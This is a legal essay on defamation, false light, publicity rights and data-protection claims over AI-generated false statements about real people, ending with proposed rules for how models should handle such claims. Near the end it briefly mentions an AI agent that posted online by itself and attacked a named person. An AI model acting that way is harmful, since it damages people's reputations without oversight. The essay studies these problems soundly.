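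Durkin also distinguished an ordinary searcher from Riehl, who had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and received several signs that the result was unreliable. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Google argued that such a person could follow the link to Wikipedia and discover the mistake, but Durkin thought many people would not, since a citation makes further research seem unnecessary. The broadcasters' study of AI assistants found many citations that did not support the answers, which suggests the problem goes well beyond Keene.

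Durkin's approach seems right for search summaries. A general warning that answers may include mistakes gives readers no particular reason to doubt the one about Keene. It also becomes less persuasive as models improve. In a post collected in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. He quotes OpenAI's warning, published with GPT-4, that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

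The courts also disagree about whether a particular reader has to believe the statement. In Georgia, Riehl's disbelief was enough to defeat the claim. Adams held that a Delaware plaintiff only has to show that someone would understand the statement as defamatory. The Georgia approach makes sense when only one person saw the falsehood and dismissed it almost at once. It is harder to apply to a large audience, because almost any falsehood will convince some readers and a plaintiff can seldom identify them.

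### Notice and fault

The most important difference between *Walters* and the cases against Google is probably *notice*, which means that someone has complained to the company that its model is making a particular false statement. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that ChatGPT would probably give Riehl a false answer. Starbuck and Keene both say they told Google about the false statements. In advice to plaintiffs, the law firm Benesch calls an isolated hallucination "a hard case" and recommends emphasising repeated statements, a failure to correct them, and earlier complaints.

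Notice proves actual malice only if someone at the company knew of the particular falsehood or had serious doubts about it. Courts require plaintiffs to show that the people responsible for the publication had this knowledge themselves. This is fairly easy with a newspaper, because a reporter wrote the story and an editor approved it, but no employee wrote or read the statements about Starbuck before users saw them.

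Google argued that Starbuck had sent his letters to its lawyers instead of its engineers, and that he had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no precedent that required him to write to the engineers or propose a fix. She had not seen the letters, but she reasoned that it was enough, on a motion to dismiss, that they might have identified all 22 statements and reached the people who police the model's output, and that those people might then have failed to act.

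It will be much harder to prove. Both letters predate all 22 statements, and Google could not have learned from a complaint in August about one false accusation that its model would invent a shooting in October. At most, Google would have learned that the model was unreliable about Starbuck. Whether that knowledge amounts to recklessness is an open question. The Georgia court rejected a broader argument, that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT made mistakes, but a known problem with one named person is much more specific.

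Keene's allegations fit the requirement better. The claim that he was serving a life sentence in Butner appeared in 2025 and again in June 2026, after he had complained and, he says, Google had apologised. If he can prove this, Google knew that the exact statement was false and its product repeated it a year later. Google could still argue that it tried to correct the error and failed, which might be careless but not necessarily reckless.

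Adams also relied on an older rule that a fabricated story can be evidence of actual malice and counted the AI's invented sources in Starbuck's favour. The rule works for people because anyone who makes up a source knows that it is false. A language model can invent a source without anyone knowing, so the invented sources are little evidence of what anyone at Google thought.

A private plaintiff who only has to prove negligence has an easier case. If the Minnesota courts treat Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it can argue that Google did not take reasonable care, but it will need the evidence of good practice that Walters failed to provide. No American court has yet decided what reasonable care requires of a company that runs a language model.

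### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. If a Facebook user libels someone, that person can sue the user but generally not Meta. The protection covers only information from another "information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composed a false statement seems to fit that definition itself.

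Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The argument is strongest in a case like Murray's, where the accusation allegedly appears only in the AI Overview and has no other author. It is weaker if a model copies a libel word for word from someone's website, because the website's author provided that information. A summary that exaggerates a real document, as in the Grybniak case, falls between the two. The company could claim protection for what the document contained, but the exaggeration would be the company's own content.

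Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and it assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. OpenAI's victory in *Walters* did not rest on Section 230, and the defense does not appear in published accounts of Google's arguments in *Keene*. The companies may either expect to lose on the point or not want to risk a precedent.

The nearest ruling, *Bouck*, comes from a different kind of case, one with implications for AI-generated advertising. The court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the court made no factual findings and that other courts need not follow the ruling. The reasoning would apply at least as well to a chatbot, which usually writes the whole statement itself.

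### What a false light claim would have changed

Starbuck and Keene each plead a single count of defamation, and Walters's failed suit also claimed only defamation. Georgia recognises false light, but the tort requires publicity, and ChatGPT gave the accusation to one journalist, who did not believe it. The court could therefore have dismissed a false light claim by Walters sooner, without considering disclaimers or OpenAI's expert. Walters would still have had to prove actual malice, and his concession that he suffered no actual damages presumably covered distress.

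Starbuck would have gained very little from a false light claim. All 22 statements would damage his reputation if people believed them, so he did not need a tort for falsehoods that are not discreditable. He would have had to prove the same level of fault as for defamation. He could already rely on his distress in a defamation suit under *West v. Media General*, the decision in which Tennessee adopted false light. Courts that reject false light as a duplicate of defamation could cite his case in support.

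Starbuck would also have faced a new problem with the publicity requirement. A single false story read by 2.8 million people has plainly reached the public. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and his figure of 2.8 million counts everyone who supposedly received any falsehood about him. Perhaps a few hundred people read about the riot and a few dozen about the shooting, in conversations nobody else saw. A court could add these conversations together, reasoning that one system portrayed him falsely to a huge audience, or it could treat each as a private communication. No court seems to have decided which is right.

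False light might have helped Keene more. His audience allegedly includes family, friends and acquaintances, and some Illinois courts count disclosure to people with a special relationship to the plaintiff as publicity. AI Overviews are also closer to publications than chatbot conversations are, since many people who type the same search may see roughly the same answer. He would still have to prove knowledge or recklessness, as he does now.

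Keene was convicted of a drug offence, so Google could answer a defamation claim over the milder statements by arguing that calling him a "kingpin" does little further damage to his reputation. A false light claim would instead depend on whether the exaggeration was highly offensive. Keene also alleges that one overview said his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". That might be a serious misrepresentation of someone who earned a pardon and wrote a successful memoir, even though it is partly true.

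Wolf River could not sue for false light because it is a company. The professor in *Battle* could have, but falsely implying that someone was convicted of terrorism is defamatory anyway.

None of these suits is mainly about an invented quotation. BCLP lists "libel by misquote" as one of four ways AI output could lead to litigation, but the early American suits it discusses illustrate only juxtaposition and hallucination. False light would best fit a claim by someone in Shambaugh's or Sableman's position, though such a person may have the least reason to pay a lawyer to bring it.

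Benesch suggests false light claims to plaintiffs who would struggle to prove defamation. No American court appears to have ruled on such a claim against an AI developer, though plaintiffs may have included one in suits that attracted little attention. A class action from January 2026 makes a similar claim. According to Quinn Emanuel, the plaintiff alleges that xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images from photographs she had posted, and sues for defamation because the images gave a "false impression" of the people in them.

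### Suits over the use of someone's name

The *right of publicity* lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. It comes from the last of Prosser's four kinds of privacy case. The wrong is using the name or likeness without permission, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that anything false was said.

In March 2026, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin relied on this right when she sued Superhuman, which owns the writing program Grammarly. Grammarly had offered paying users an "expert review" of their writing, with AI-generated comments "inspired" by real authors and academics. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that the experts included Stephen King and Steven Pinker, that some were dead, and that the company appears to have asked none of them. Grammarly has since withdrawn the tool.

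Angwin's complaint is partly about money and partly about false attribution. Top Class Actions (2026) quotes her objection that Grammarly used experts' published work to produce advice that they "did not give". FindLaw reports her worry that a user who followed "her" advice and got a bad grade might blame her. This is in substance a false light complaint, but false light is not among the reported claims, which are for unjust enrichment and violations of California and New York publicity law.

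Angwin had good reasons to bring a publicity claim. New York does not recognise false light, but its Civil Rights Law contains the statute that Spahn used against his invented biography. A publicity claim also avoids the argument that the word "inspired" made clear to users that the advice was not really hers. That argument might defeat a claim based on deception, but it does not show that Angwin agreed to the use of her name. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John Koeltl in Manhattan, and there seems to be no ruling on the merits yet.

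Kyland Young, a former contestant on the television programme *Big Brother*, sued the company behind Reface, an AI app that lets users swap their faces with those of other people. He alleged that the company violated his right of publicity by using his image without permission. In September 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*. An appeals court agreed in December 2024 that federal copyright law did not block the claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024). Neither ruling decided whether the company had violated Young's rights.

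The right of publicity fits Angwin's case because Grammarly sold a feature that used her name. It would probably not help someone whom a chatbot misquotes in an ordinary answer, even if the user pays a monthly subscription, because the company is selling the chatbot, not that person's identity. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot gives advice in the voice of a particular expert at a user's request.

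## Legal protection against false attribution outside the United States

American law offers little to people whose only complaint is that a quote attributed to them is false. German and Italian courts recognise personality rights, which let people control how others present them, including the words others attribute to them. The European Union's data protection law also gives people a right to accurate information about themselves, even when an error is not offensive and does not harm their reputation. Canada, England and Australia rely mainly on defamation, although an Ontario court adopted false light in 2019.

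### Germany: invented interviews and false quotations

Germany's general right of personality comes from a case about false attribution. In 1952 a newspaper criticised Hjalmar Schacht, once Hitler's economics minister, and Schacht's lawyer wrote to demand a correction. The newspaper shortened the letter and printed it among its readers' letters, so the lawyer seemed to be offering a personal opinion. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, ruled for the lawyer in 1954. According to the University of Greifswald's *Äußerungsrecht* (2025), a set of lecture notes, this decision recognised the right.

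Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, sued an illustrated weekly for publishing an interview about her private life that a freelance journalist had made up. The civil courts awarded her 15,000 marks. The publisher objected that no statute allowed money for this kind of injury, but the Federal Constitutional Court (1973) rejected the objection. German courts can therefore award money for serious violations of the right of personality even if the victim lost no money. Press freedom gave the publisher little protection because an invented interview contributes nothing to forming public opinion.

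In June 1980 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided two cases about political quotations on the same day. In one, Erhard Eppler, a Social Democrat, had sued over a model speech that the rival Christian Democrats gave their campaigners, according to which he wanted to test how much strain the economy could bear. The court held that the right of personality protects people against invented statements that damage the social standing they have defined for themselves, even if the statements are neither private nor dishonourable. Eppler still lost. The lower court had required him to prove that he never made the remark, and the Constitutional Court accepted this, though it expected the party to explain where the remark came from. Hardly anyone can prove that they never said something, so a duty to produce a source would greatly help people whom a chatbot misquotes.

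The other case concerned the novelist Heinrich Böll. After terrorists murdered a senior Berlin judge in 1974, a television commentator accused Böll of helping prepare the ground for violence and quoted him as calling the constitutional state a "dung heap". The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Böll's claim, reasoning that an ordinary reader could have understood his writings that way. The Federal Constitutional Court (1980) set that judgment aside. It held that freedom of opinion does not protect an inaccurate quotation, and that a critic who presents one interpretation of an ambiguous remark must make clear that it is an interpretation. Böll eventually received 40,000 marks.

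Eleven years later, in *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected much the same "rational interpretation" defence. Böll's claim had depended more on whether the words were his, while Masson also had to show that the false quotations injured his reputation and that Malcolm was at least reckless.

It is less clear whether the German right would protect someone like Shambaugh, whose invented quotes matched opinions Shambaugh really held. Eppler's test requires some damage to the person's chosen standing, and a court might find none when the quotes reflect the person's real views. The Federal Constitutional Court (1998) applied a similar limit in the case of an artist who appeared, in a magazine interview, to say that artists need Scientology to survive. The right covers a false claim that someone belongs to a group only if the claim matters to the person's identity and harms their public image.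 Florida required something similar of Edith Rapp.

These principles are still in use. AfP (2025), a German media law journal, lists a Frankfurt appeals court decision from January 2025 that treats falsified quotations as a violation of the right.

### Italy: the right to personal identity

Italian courts recognised the same interest under a more direct name. In 1974 a judge in Rome ruled for a couple who supported divorce but whose photograph had appeared on a poster against it. The poster falsely attributed a view to them, though not one that would have damaged their reputation.

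The leading case was decided in Italy in 1985. Umberto Veronesi, a well-known cancer specialist, had told an interviewer that all cigarettes cause cancer, although some are less harmful than others. A cigarette advertisement then cited him for the claim that cigarettes of its type almost halved the risk. The Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, held that this violated his *right to personal identity*. It defined the right as an interest in not having others distort one's intellectual, political, social, religious, ideological or professional outlook. The distortion does not have to damage the person's honour. Some readers may have thought the advice sensible, but it made Veronesi, who had campaigned against smoking, appear to promote cigarettes.

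This right is close to false light, but it doesn't require the portrayal to be highly offensive. The distortion must instead affect something important about who the person is, so a wrong birthday would presumably not qualify.

### Canada, England and Australia

In *Yenovkian v. Gulian* (2019), a father ran a long online campaign against his former wife, accusing her of kidnapping, child abuse and fraud, and posted videos of their children. Justice Kristjanson of the Ontario Superior Court adopted false light in the terms of section 652E, describing the wrong as presenting people "not as worse than they are, but as other than they are". That description would fit Veronesi's complaint very well. The tort was hardly necessary in *Yenovkian*, since accusations of kidnapping and child abuse are plainly defamatory. The court awarded the mother $300,000 in all, including $100,000 for false light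 and publicising private facts.

The ruling does not bind courts in other provinces, and no provincial court of appeal seems to have decided whether to follow it. Judges in Alberta, Nova Scotia and Saskatchewan have since recognised a related tort, publicising private facts, which concerns true information. British Columbia and some other provinces have privacy statutes, and Quebec protects privacy and reputation through its Civil Code.

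England has no false light tort, so claimants use the closest available tort. In 1990 journalists from the Sunday Sport entered the hospital room of Gorden Kaye, an actor recovering from brain surgery, photographed him and recorded what they called an interview. Kaye was in no state to consent and could not remember it afterwards. The Court of Appeal found no right of privacy that protected him. It relied on the tort of *malicious falsehood*, which normally requires financial loss, and only stopped the newspaper from claiming that he had agreed to the interview. English courts have since developed a claim for misuse of private information.

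English copyright law also forbids naming someone as the author of a work they did not write. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark relied on this rule against the Evening Standard, which was running a parody of his famous diaries under his name and photograph. Each column identified the real author, but the judge found that many readers would miss this. The law would be hard to apply to an invented quote of a sentence or two, which may be too short to count as a work.

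The remaining claim is libel. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, explain that English libel law does not require intention, which makes it easier for claimants than American law. Since 2013, however, claimants have had to show serious harm to their reputation, and a falsehood that nobody believed would not harm it.

A claimant also has to show that the company published the words. In 2009 an English judge held that Google had not published search snippets that attached words such as "scam" to a training company, because Google generated them automatically, without human review. Binns and Edwards doubt that this decision would survive today, since companies deliberately design and tune their algorithms. A Canadian court followed the decision, but an Australian court objected that search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them".

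This disagreement could matter for Ashley MacIsaac's $1.5 million claim against Google over the AI Overview that listed MacIsaac as a sex offender. Canadian defamation law presumes that a defamatory statement is false and caused harm, and does not require the claimant to prove fault. MacIsaac therefore does not have to prove the points that were hardest to prove in the American cases, but Google can still deny that it published anything. That argument seems weaker for an overview than for a snippet, because a snippet is usually an extract from someone else's page. A false light claim would add little, because the accusation is obviously defamatory and MacIsaac would have to prove that Google knew the accusation was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

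No Australian court has ruled on a comparable case. In 2023 Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. According to Binns and Edwards, he apparently dropped the matter in February 2024.

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes another Australian mistake. In 2025 a graphic designer illustrated a Sydney Morning Herald story about a three-year-old who disappeared in 1970. Google's AI summary then named the designer as the alleged murderer, apparently because the designer's credit appeared with the story. Google quickly corrected the error.

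### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making a series of false statements in its AI Overviews. The judgment is dated May 28, 2026, although *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) and some later reports give the date as June 12.

The claimants were a Munich publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When a user typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete offered to add the German word for "scam". In January 2026 the suggested search produced two overviews, both of which began with "Yes". According to one, the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions and kept changing its name. Both cited a law firm's warning that was about another company and did not mention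 the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

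German law treats a search engine that lists other people's pages as an *indirect interferer*, which does not have to act until someone points out an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich judges treated Google as a *direct interferer*, responsible for its own statements. Google's overviews answered the question in their own words, arranged the material under their own headings and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. Most importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

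The court gave three reasons for not extending the search engine's protection to overviews. First, people need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without overviews because the links already make the information accessible. Second, Google can check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, but it often cannot find out whether a stranger's web page is true. Third, extending the protection would leave people with nobody to sue over a false statement that was not obviously unlawful, because the owners of the linked pages had never made it.

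Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that a statement can be unlawful even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, because many people read only the headline. The overviews were complete answers and did not hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that they would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Judge Durkin reasoned similarly in *Keene*, but his ruling only allowed the case to continue.

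An order to stop does not require proof of fault, so the publishers did not need to show what anyone at Google knew. The judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

Google had to prove the most damaging factual claims, such as that the publishers kept demanding money from customers who had paid. It produced negative customer reviews, but the court did not accept anonymous reviews as proof. The publishers had to disprove the milder claim that they worked with a particular debt collection agency, and they lost on that point because they offered no evidence. They also lost over the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which the judges said neither overview contained. This is puzzling, because the first overview, as Munich Regional Court I reproduced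 it, ended by warning of a scam that sold subscriptions this way.

The court treated the statement that the shop was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm produced the opinion and nobody at the company held it. The opinion also rested on false facts. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that statements in overviews have no free speech protection, but the judges did not deny protection entirely.

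Each violation of the order could cost Google up to €250,000. The order is not limited to Germany. It applies even though the original overviews have disappeared, because the algorithm could produce them again. It is a preliminary injunction and awards no damages. Google announced an appeal, so the ruling may be overturned.

The claimants were companies, so the case was about lost business reputation, not personal identity. The corporate version of the personality right protects a firm's standing as a business or employer. The case is therefore weak authority for Shambaugh or Sableman, whose complaint was about their own words. But its reasoning about responsibility should also apply to individuals, who if anything have stronger rights.

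### Other German cases

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received public money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must make sure Grok does not repeat the claim. Campact is an association, so the ruling did not concern an individual's rights. Publication is also easier to establish here than in most chatbot conversations, because anyone on X could see the exchange.

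A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot described the clinic's two managing doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title neither held. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. The title was flattering, like the medal invented for Warren Spahn, but the claim was that it misled patients rather than that it wronged the doctors. Vetrugno notes that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle how far companies are responsible for what their chatbots write.

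Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court sided with Google in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges saw overviews as summaries of other people's websites and thought users did too. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this approach, partly because holding search engines responsible for every answer could lead them to suppress too much. The Berlin reasoning works for a summary that matches its sources, but it is much less convincing for the Munich overviews, whose worst claims were not in the sources.

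### The right to accurate data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives living people rights over information about them. Companies that process the information must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. People can demand a correction, or in some circumstances erasure, and can complain to a national regulator for free. They do not need to show that an error was offensive, that anyone believed it or that the company was careless. The law makes exceptions for journalism and freedom of expression, without which it could threaten ordinary reporting. Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU, and Sableman's firm used them to have an invented quote removed.

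Reuben Binns, who researches computing at Oxford, learned of a similar quote on a clickbait website. In an article about whether AI could replace the actor who played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films, Binns supposedly said, "Robots may be able to mimic emotions, but they cannot feel them". The site also wrongly placed Binns at Cambridge. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quote.

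The opinion attributed to Binns is bland, so he would have trouble proving serious harm for libel or high offence for false light. His best argument on reputation is that the quote associates him with a ridiculous website. The GDPR requires only that the quote be inaccurate and about an identifiable person, and the wrong university counts as an inaccuracy just as the invented words do. The website's owners may be hard to find, so Binns and Edwards ask whether he could make the same demand of the model's developer.

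Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which made the false claims more frightening. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the false information and change the model, and to fine the company. There does not appear to be a published decision yet.

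As far as anyone knows, only Holmen received that answer, so false light and defamation claims would both fail for lack of an audience. Data protection law does not require an audience, so it applies to a falsehood in a private conversation, even before an employer or neighbour asks the same question.

Regulators and scholars disagree about whether these rights apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, only fragments of words and the patterns that connect them. Binns and Edwards reply that such patterns can identify people, as when "2008 US Presidential Election winner" leads to "Obama". The law also treats the contents of an encrypted file as personal data, even though they are unreadable until someone decodes them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national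 regulators, decided that the answer depends on the model. The dispute matters little in Holmen's case, since an answer that names him and describes his children is personal data wherever it came from.

### Correcting a model's weights

OpenAI's main objection is practical. When noyb filed an earlier complaint about a wrong birthday, the company replied that it could not correct a single fact in ChatGPT and could only block information about the person. Training a model adjusts billions of numbers called *weights*. No single weight holds a birthday, so OpenAI can't correct one by changing a person's entry, as it could in a database.

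Developers can change some of what a model says without retraining it from scratch. Binns and Edwards describe research that traced particular facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, to particular computations inside a model. The researchers changed the model's answer by adjusting some weights, and the change held when they reworded the question. Later researchers inserted tens of thousands of facts this way. Developers can also use *unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training texts. Both methods can damage the model's other abilities, and neither had been shown to work on the scale of the roughly three million removal requests that Google processed for its search engine in five years.

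Binns and Edwards think unlearning would suit people who appear online often enough for a model to learn about them but rarely enough for developers to find every text about them. Models are most likely to invent things about much the same people.

A better version of the objection is that a fabrication often has no stored entry to correct. Presumably no training text called Holmen a murderer. The model had too little information about him and made up the rest, and removing the information it did have might only lead it to make up more. An invented quote may also come out differently each time, and a developer cannot test every question that might produce it, since small changes of wording can change the answer.

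The GDPR, however, requires accurate information and reasonable steps, but does not require any particular way of editing weights. A company can train the model further, have it answer from reliable documents or filter a person's name, though Binns and Edwards warn that each of these will sometimes fail. In Munich, Google could have compared the overview with the pages it cited. Since editing weights is difficult, it is reasonable not to demand a guarantee that an error will never return, but a company should still act once it knows about one.

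Binns and Edwards suggest that when complete correction is impossible, how much a company must do should depend on how serious the violation is and how much harm it causes. On that view, OpenAI would owe Holmen much more effort than it would owe Binns. The right to accuracy applies whether or not a falsehood is offensive, but it can probably require more work, within reason, when the falsehood is more offensive.

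## From the elements of false light to a rule for models

A court applies false light to words that have already reached the public, and it hears both sides before deciding whether they were false. A model has only the user's request, any documents it can open and what it retained from training. Four of the tort's elements can still become questions for a model to answer as it writes: whether the text is about an identifiable real person, whether anything supports the claim, whether a reasonable person in the subject's position would find the claim highly offensive if it were false, and whether readers will take it as fact. Publicity and fault are much harder to turn into such questions.

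### Identifying the person

A model can usually recognise when a request names a real person, but under the tort a description can be enough to identify someone. If a story says that the married mayor of a particular small town takes bribes, people in the town will know who it is about even without a name. The model should therefore consider whom readers will recognise, whether or not the person is named.

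Courts rarely face the problem of conflating two people, because the plaintiff can identify himself. A model that finds a conviction under the right surname still has to check that the age, home town or occupation matches. If it can't determine whether this is the same person, it can tell the user that several people share the name.

False light protects only living people because the injury is to their feelings. A rule for models need not keep this limit entirely. A made-up quote from Winston Churchill misleads readers as much as one from a living minister. Wolf River Electric says it lost customers because of an invented lawsuit, although a company has no feelings to hurt. It seems sensible to apply the test of offence only to living people but to require support for claims about anybody.

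### Support instead of falsity

A model often can't establish that a claim is false, but it can check whether anything supports it. The rule therefore prohibits unsupported claims, even those that are true, which makes it stricter than the tort, which requires falsity. It also avoids the problem Erhard Eppler faced in Germany, where he lost his case because he could not prove that he had never made the remark his opponents attributed to him.

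Support can be a document the model has open, or a fact that its training text repeats in many places, such as Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up. An association between a name and a subject is not support. Lemley's articles about trade secrets, for example, were no evidence that Lemley had stolen any. The wording of a question is not support either, so "What was Jane Doe convicted of?" does not show that she was convicted. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company updated the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and clarified how they should handle false or unsupported premises.

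A model should check whether a claim is supported before it considers whether the claim would offend. If it considers offence first, it will withhold almost all misconduct, because almost all misconduct is embarrassing. This addresses the objection that a model trained to avoid false accusations will stop reporting true ones. Suppose a patient asks whether a surgeon has ever lost a medical licence. If the surgeon has, a refusal protects the surgeon rather than the patient. A model that checks for support first can report a documented suspension. Likewise, an answer about James Keene should include his ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy, but not the life sentence that Google's overviews allegedly attributed to him.

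Accusations need more care, because a document showing that prosecutors charged someone with fraud doesn't support the statement that the person committed it. The model's output has to identify who made the accusation and, if the model can find out, what came of it. Newspapers can report accusations in much the same way under the legal protection for accounts of official proceedings.

A model that checks each claim against a source could still approve a story that gives a false impression of someone. The Rocky Mountain News reported that Eddie Bueno had stayed out of trouble, but it did so near the end of a story about "Denver's Biggest Crime Family". To catch this kind of problem, a model would have to reread its draft as a hurried reader might and consider what the whole implies about each person in it. That is much harder than looking up a fact, and no developer could promise that a model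 would always manage it.

### Offence as a measure of care

A false light plaintiff has no claim unless the portrayal is highly offensive. For a model, offensiveness works better as a scale than as a threshold. The worse a claim would be if it were false, the more support the model should have before making it. If a well-calibrated model makes a hundred claims with 90% confidence, each about a different person, about ten will be wrong. Ten wrong birthdays are a nuisance, but if the claims are criminal convictions, the model will have falsely accused about ten people. Developers would have to turn this scale into confidence thresholds during training.

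The Colorado Supreme Court objected that publishers can only guess what a reasonable person would find highly offensive. This matters less for a model. A publisher that guesses wrong may owe damages, so it has reason to avoid anything that might be found offensive, whereas a model that wrongly treats a harmless claim as offensive just looks for a better source or says that it is unsure. Still, if a model hedged every sentence about every person, readers would soon ignore the hedges.

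Developers can also make the standard less vague by naming the subjects on which mistakes usually hurt. Crime, sexual conduct, professional dishonesty, serious illness, religion, political loyalty and family relationships would cover most of the cases so far. Difficult examples would help with the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. An invented embezzlement would be too obvious in the same way. A model would learn more from the story of Edith Rapp's conversion, because some readers would take it as praise.

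Rapp's case also shows how much offence depends on culture. A newspaper's editors know roughly who reads it, but one model answers people in Lagos, Salt Lake City and Jakarta. A false report that a man drinks wine is trivial if he is a French novelist but serious if he is an imam. A false report that a man is gay could put him in danger in some countries. Judging offence from the subject's position rather than the user's solves part of this problem. But a model often has no information about the subject's community, and guessing it from a surname would be stereotyping. In that case, the model can use the general list of sensitive subjects.

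Under this rule, the offensiveness of a claim determines only how much support it needs, so a model can still report a well-documented fact about a politician's conduct even if one community finds it shocking. Cultural variation would be a much bigger problem if offensiveness determined what a model could report. False light has no bearing on whether a true fact is too private to repeat.

### What readers will believe

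Henderson and colleagues give three reasons people tend to believe a chatbot's false stories: stories written in an authoritative style are usually true, chatbots are right about many things, and most people do not understand how the programs work or that they hallucinate. A model should therefore assume that readers will believe what it writes unless something in the text gives them reason not to.

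A user who asks a model to invent someone's words knows they are made up, so the question is what the next reader will think. The owner of the car-detailing business in Singapore was not deceived by the reviews he had ChatGPT write in his customers' names, but prospective customers could have been. The model could have inferred this from the request, since a fake customer review is useful only if people think it is real. A comic wedding speech in which the groom confesses to marrying for the dog is different, because the guests will know it is a joke.

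This question also protects satire, which a test of offence alone might rule out. Satire normally depends on readers recognising that it is invented. A made-up speech in which a finance minister proposes to pay off the national debt in bottle caps does not portray the minister falsely, even if the minister dislikes it. The same reasoning answers much of Judge Bergan's worry in Warren Spahn's case that a test of knowing falsehood would catch all fiction about real people.

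Deadpan satire is a harder case because some of it fools readers on purpose for a paragraph or two, and a few never notice. Alan Clark won his case against the Evening Standard even though each parody named its real author, because many readers would have missed the name. A warning above a chatbot's answer is even more easily lost, since the user may copy only the text below it. The model can make the invention harder to miss by giving the piece an obviously comic title or absurd details, which are more likely to be copied with the rest.

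A determined user can remove those too. *Reputation (Not Taylor's Version)*, a 2024 law journal note by Truong, describes AI-generated images and videos that showed Taylor Swift supporting Donald Trump. One post had more than 10.3 million views. Truong would keep existing tort law and add federal rules requiring developers to store users' prompts and attach watermarks and metadata to generated images, so that victims could identify who made a fake. Stored prompts would also help with text, but copying and pasting text would remove its metadata.

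Some inventions are objectionable even though they deceive nobody. If a sexual story about a named classmate is clearly labeled as fiction, the classmate has no false light claim, because no reader would take the story as fact. The story is still objectionable because the classmate never agreed to it and may suffer from it. Mackenyu's fans had a milder version of the same complaint about Esquire's interview. Developers need a separate rule for such cases, based on consent or harassment.

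### Publicity in private conversations

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a senator, and it invents an affair in one answer in a thousand. A thousand people read the false claim, as many as might read it in a small newspaper, but each in a separate conversation. It is uncertain whether a court would add the conversations together, as with Starbuck's 2.8 million users.

Suppose that thirty people ask a chatbot about a job applicant over a year, and it tells three of them, including the employer, that she was sacked for theft. Telling three people is almost certainly not publicity under the Restatement, though some Illinois courts might make an exception. Yet it could easily harm her more than the affair harms the senator. Models are most likely to invent things about the people whom the fewest users ask about.

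In either case, a model has no information about how many people receive the same answer, because it handles one conversation at a time. But the same model answers every user, so its way of handling a question amounts to a policy for everyone who asks it. A developer can estimate across conversations how often the model makes a certain kind of false claim and how many people ask the questions that prompt it.

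A rule for models should probably drop the publicity requirement. That requirement keeps neighbourhood gossip out of the courts, but a rule about what a model writes creates no lawsuits. European data protection law has no such requirement, so Arve Hjalmar Holmen could complain about an answer that only he had seen. The size of the audience can still affect how careful a model should be. A model should check a press release more thoroughly than a private note, and an agent that posts online by itself, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, is publishing in the ordinary sense.

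### Fault, uncertainty and knowledge

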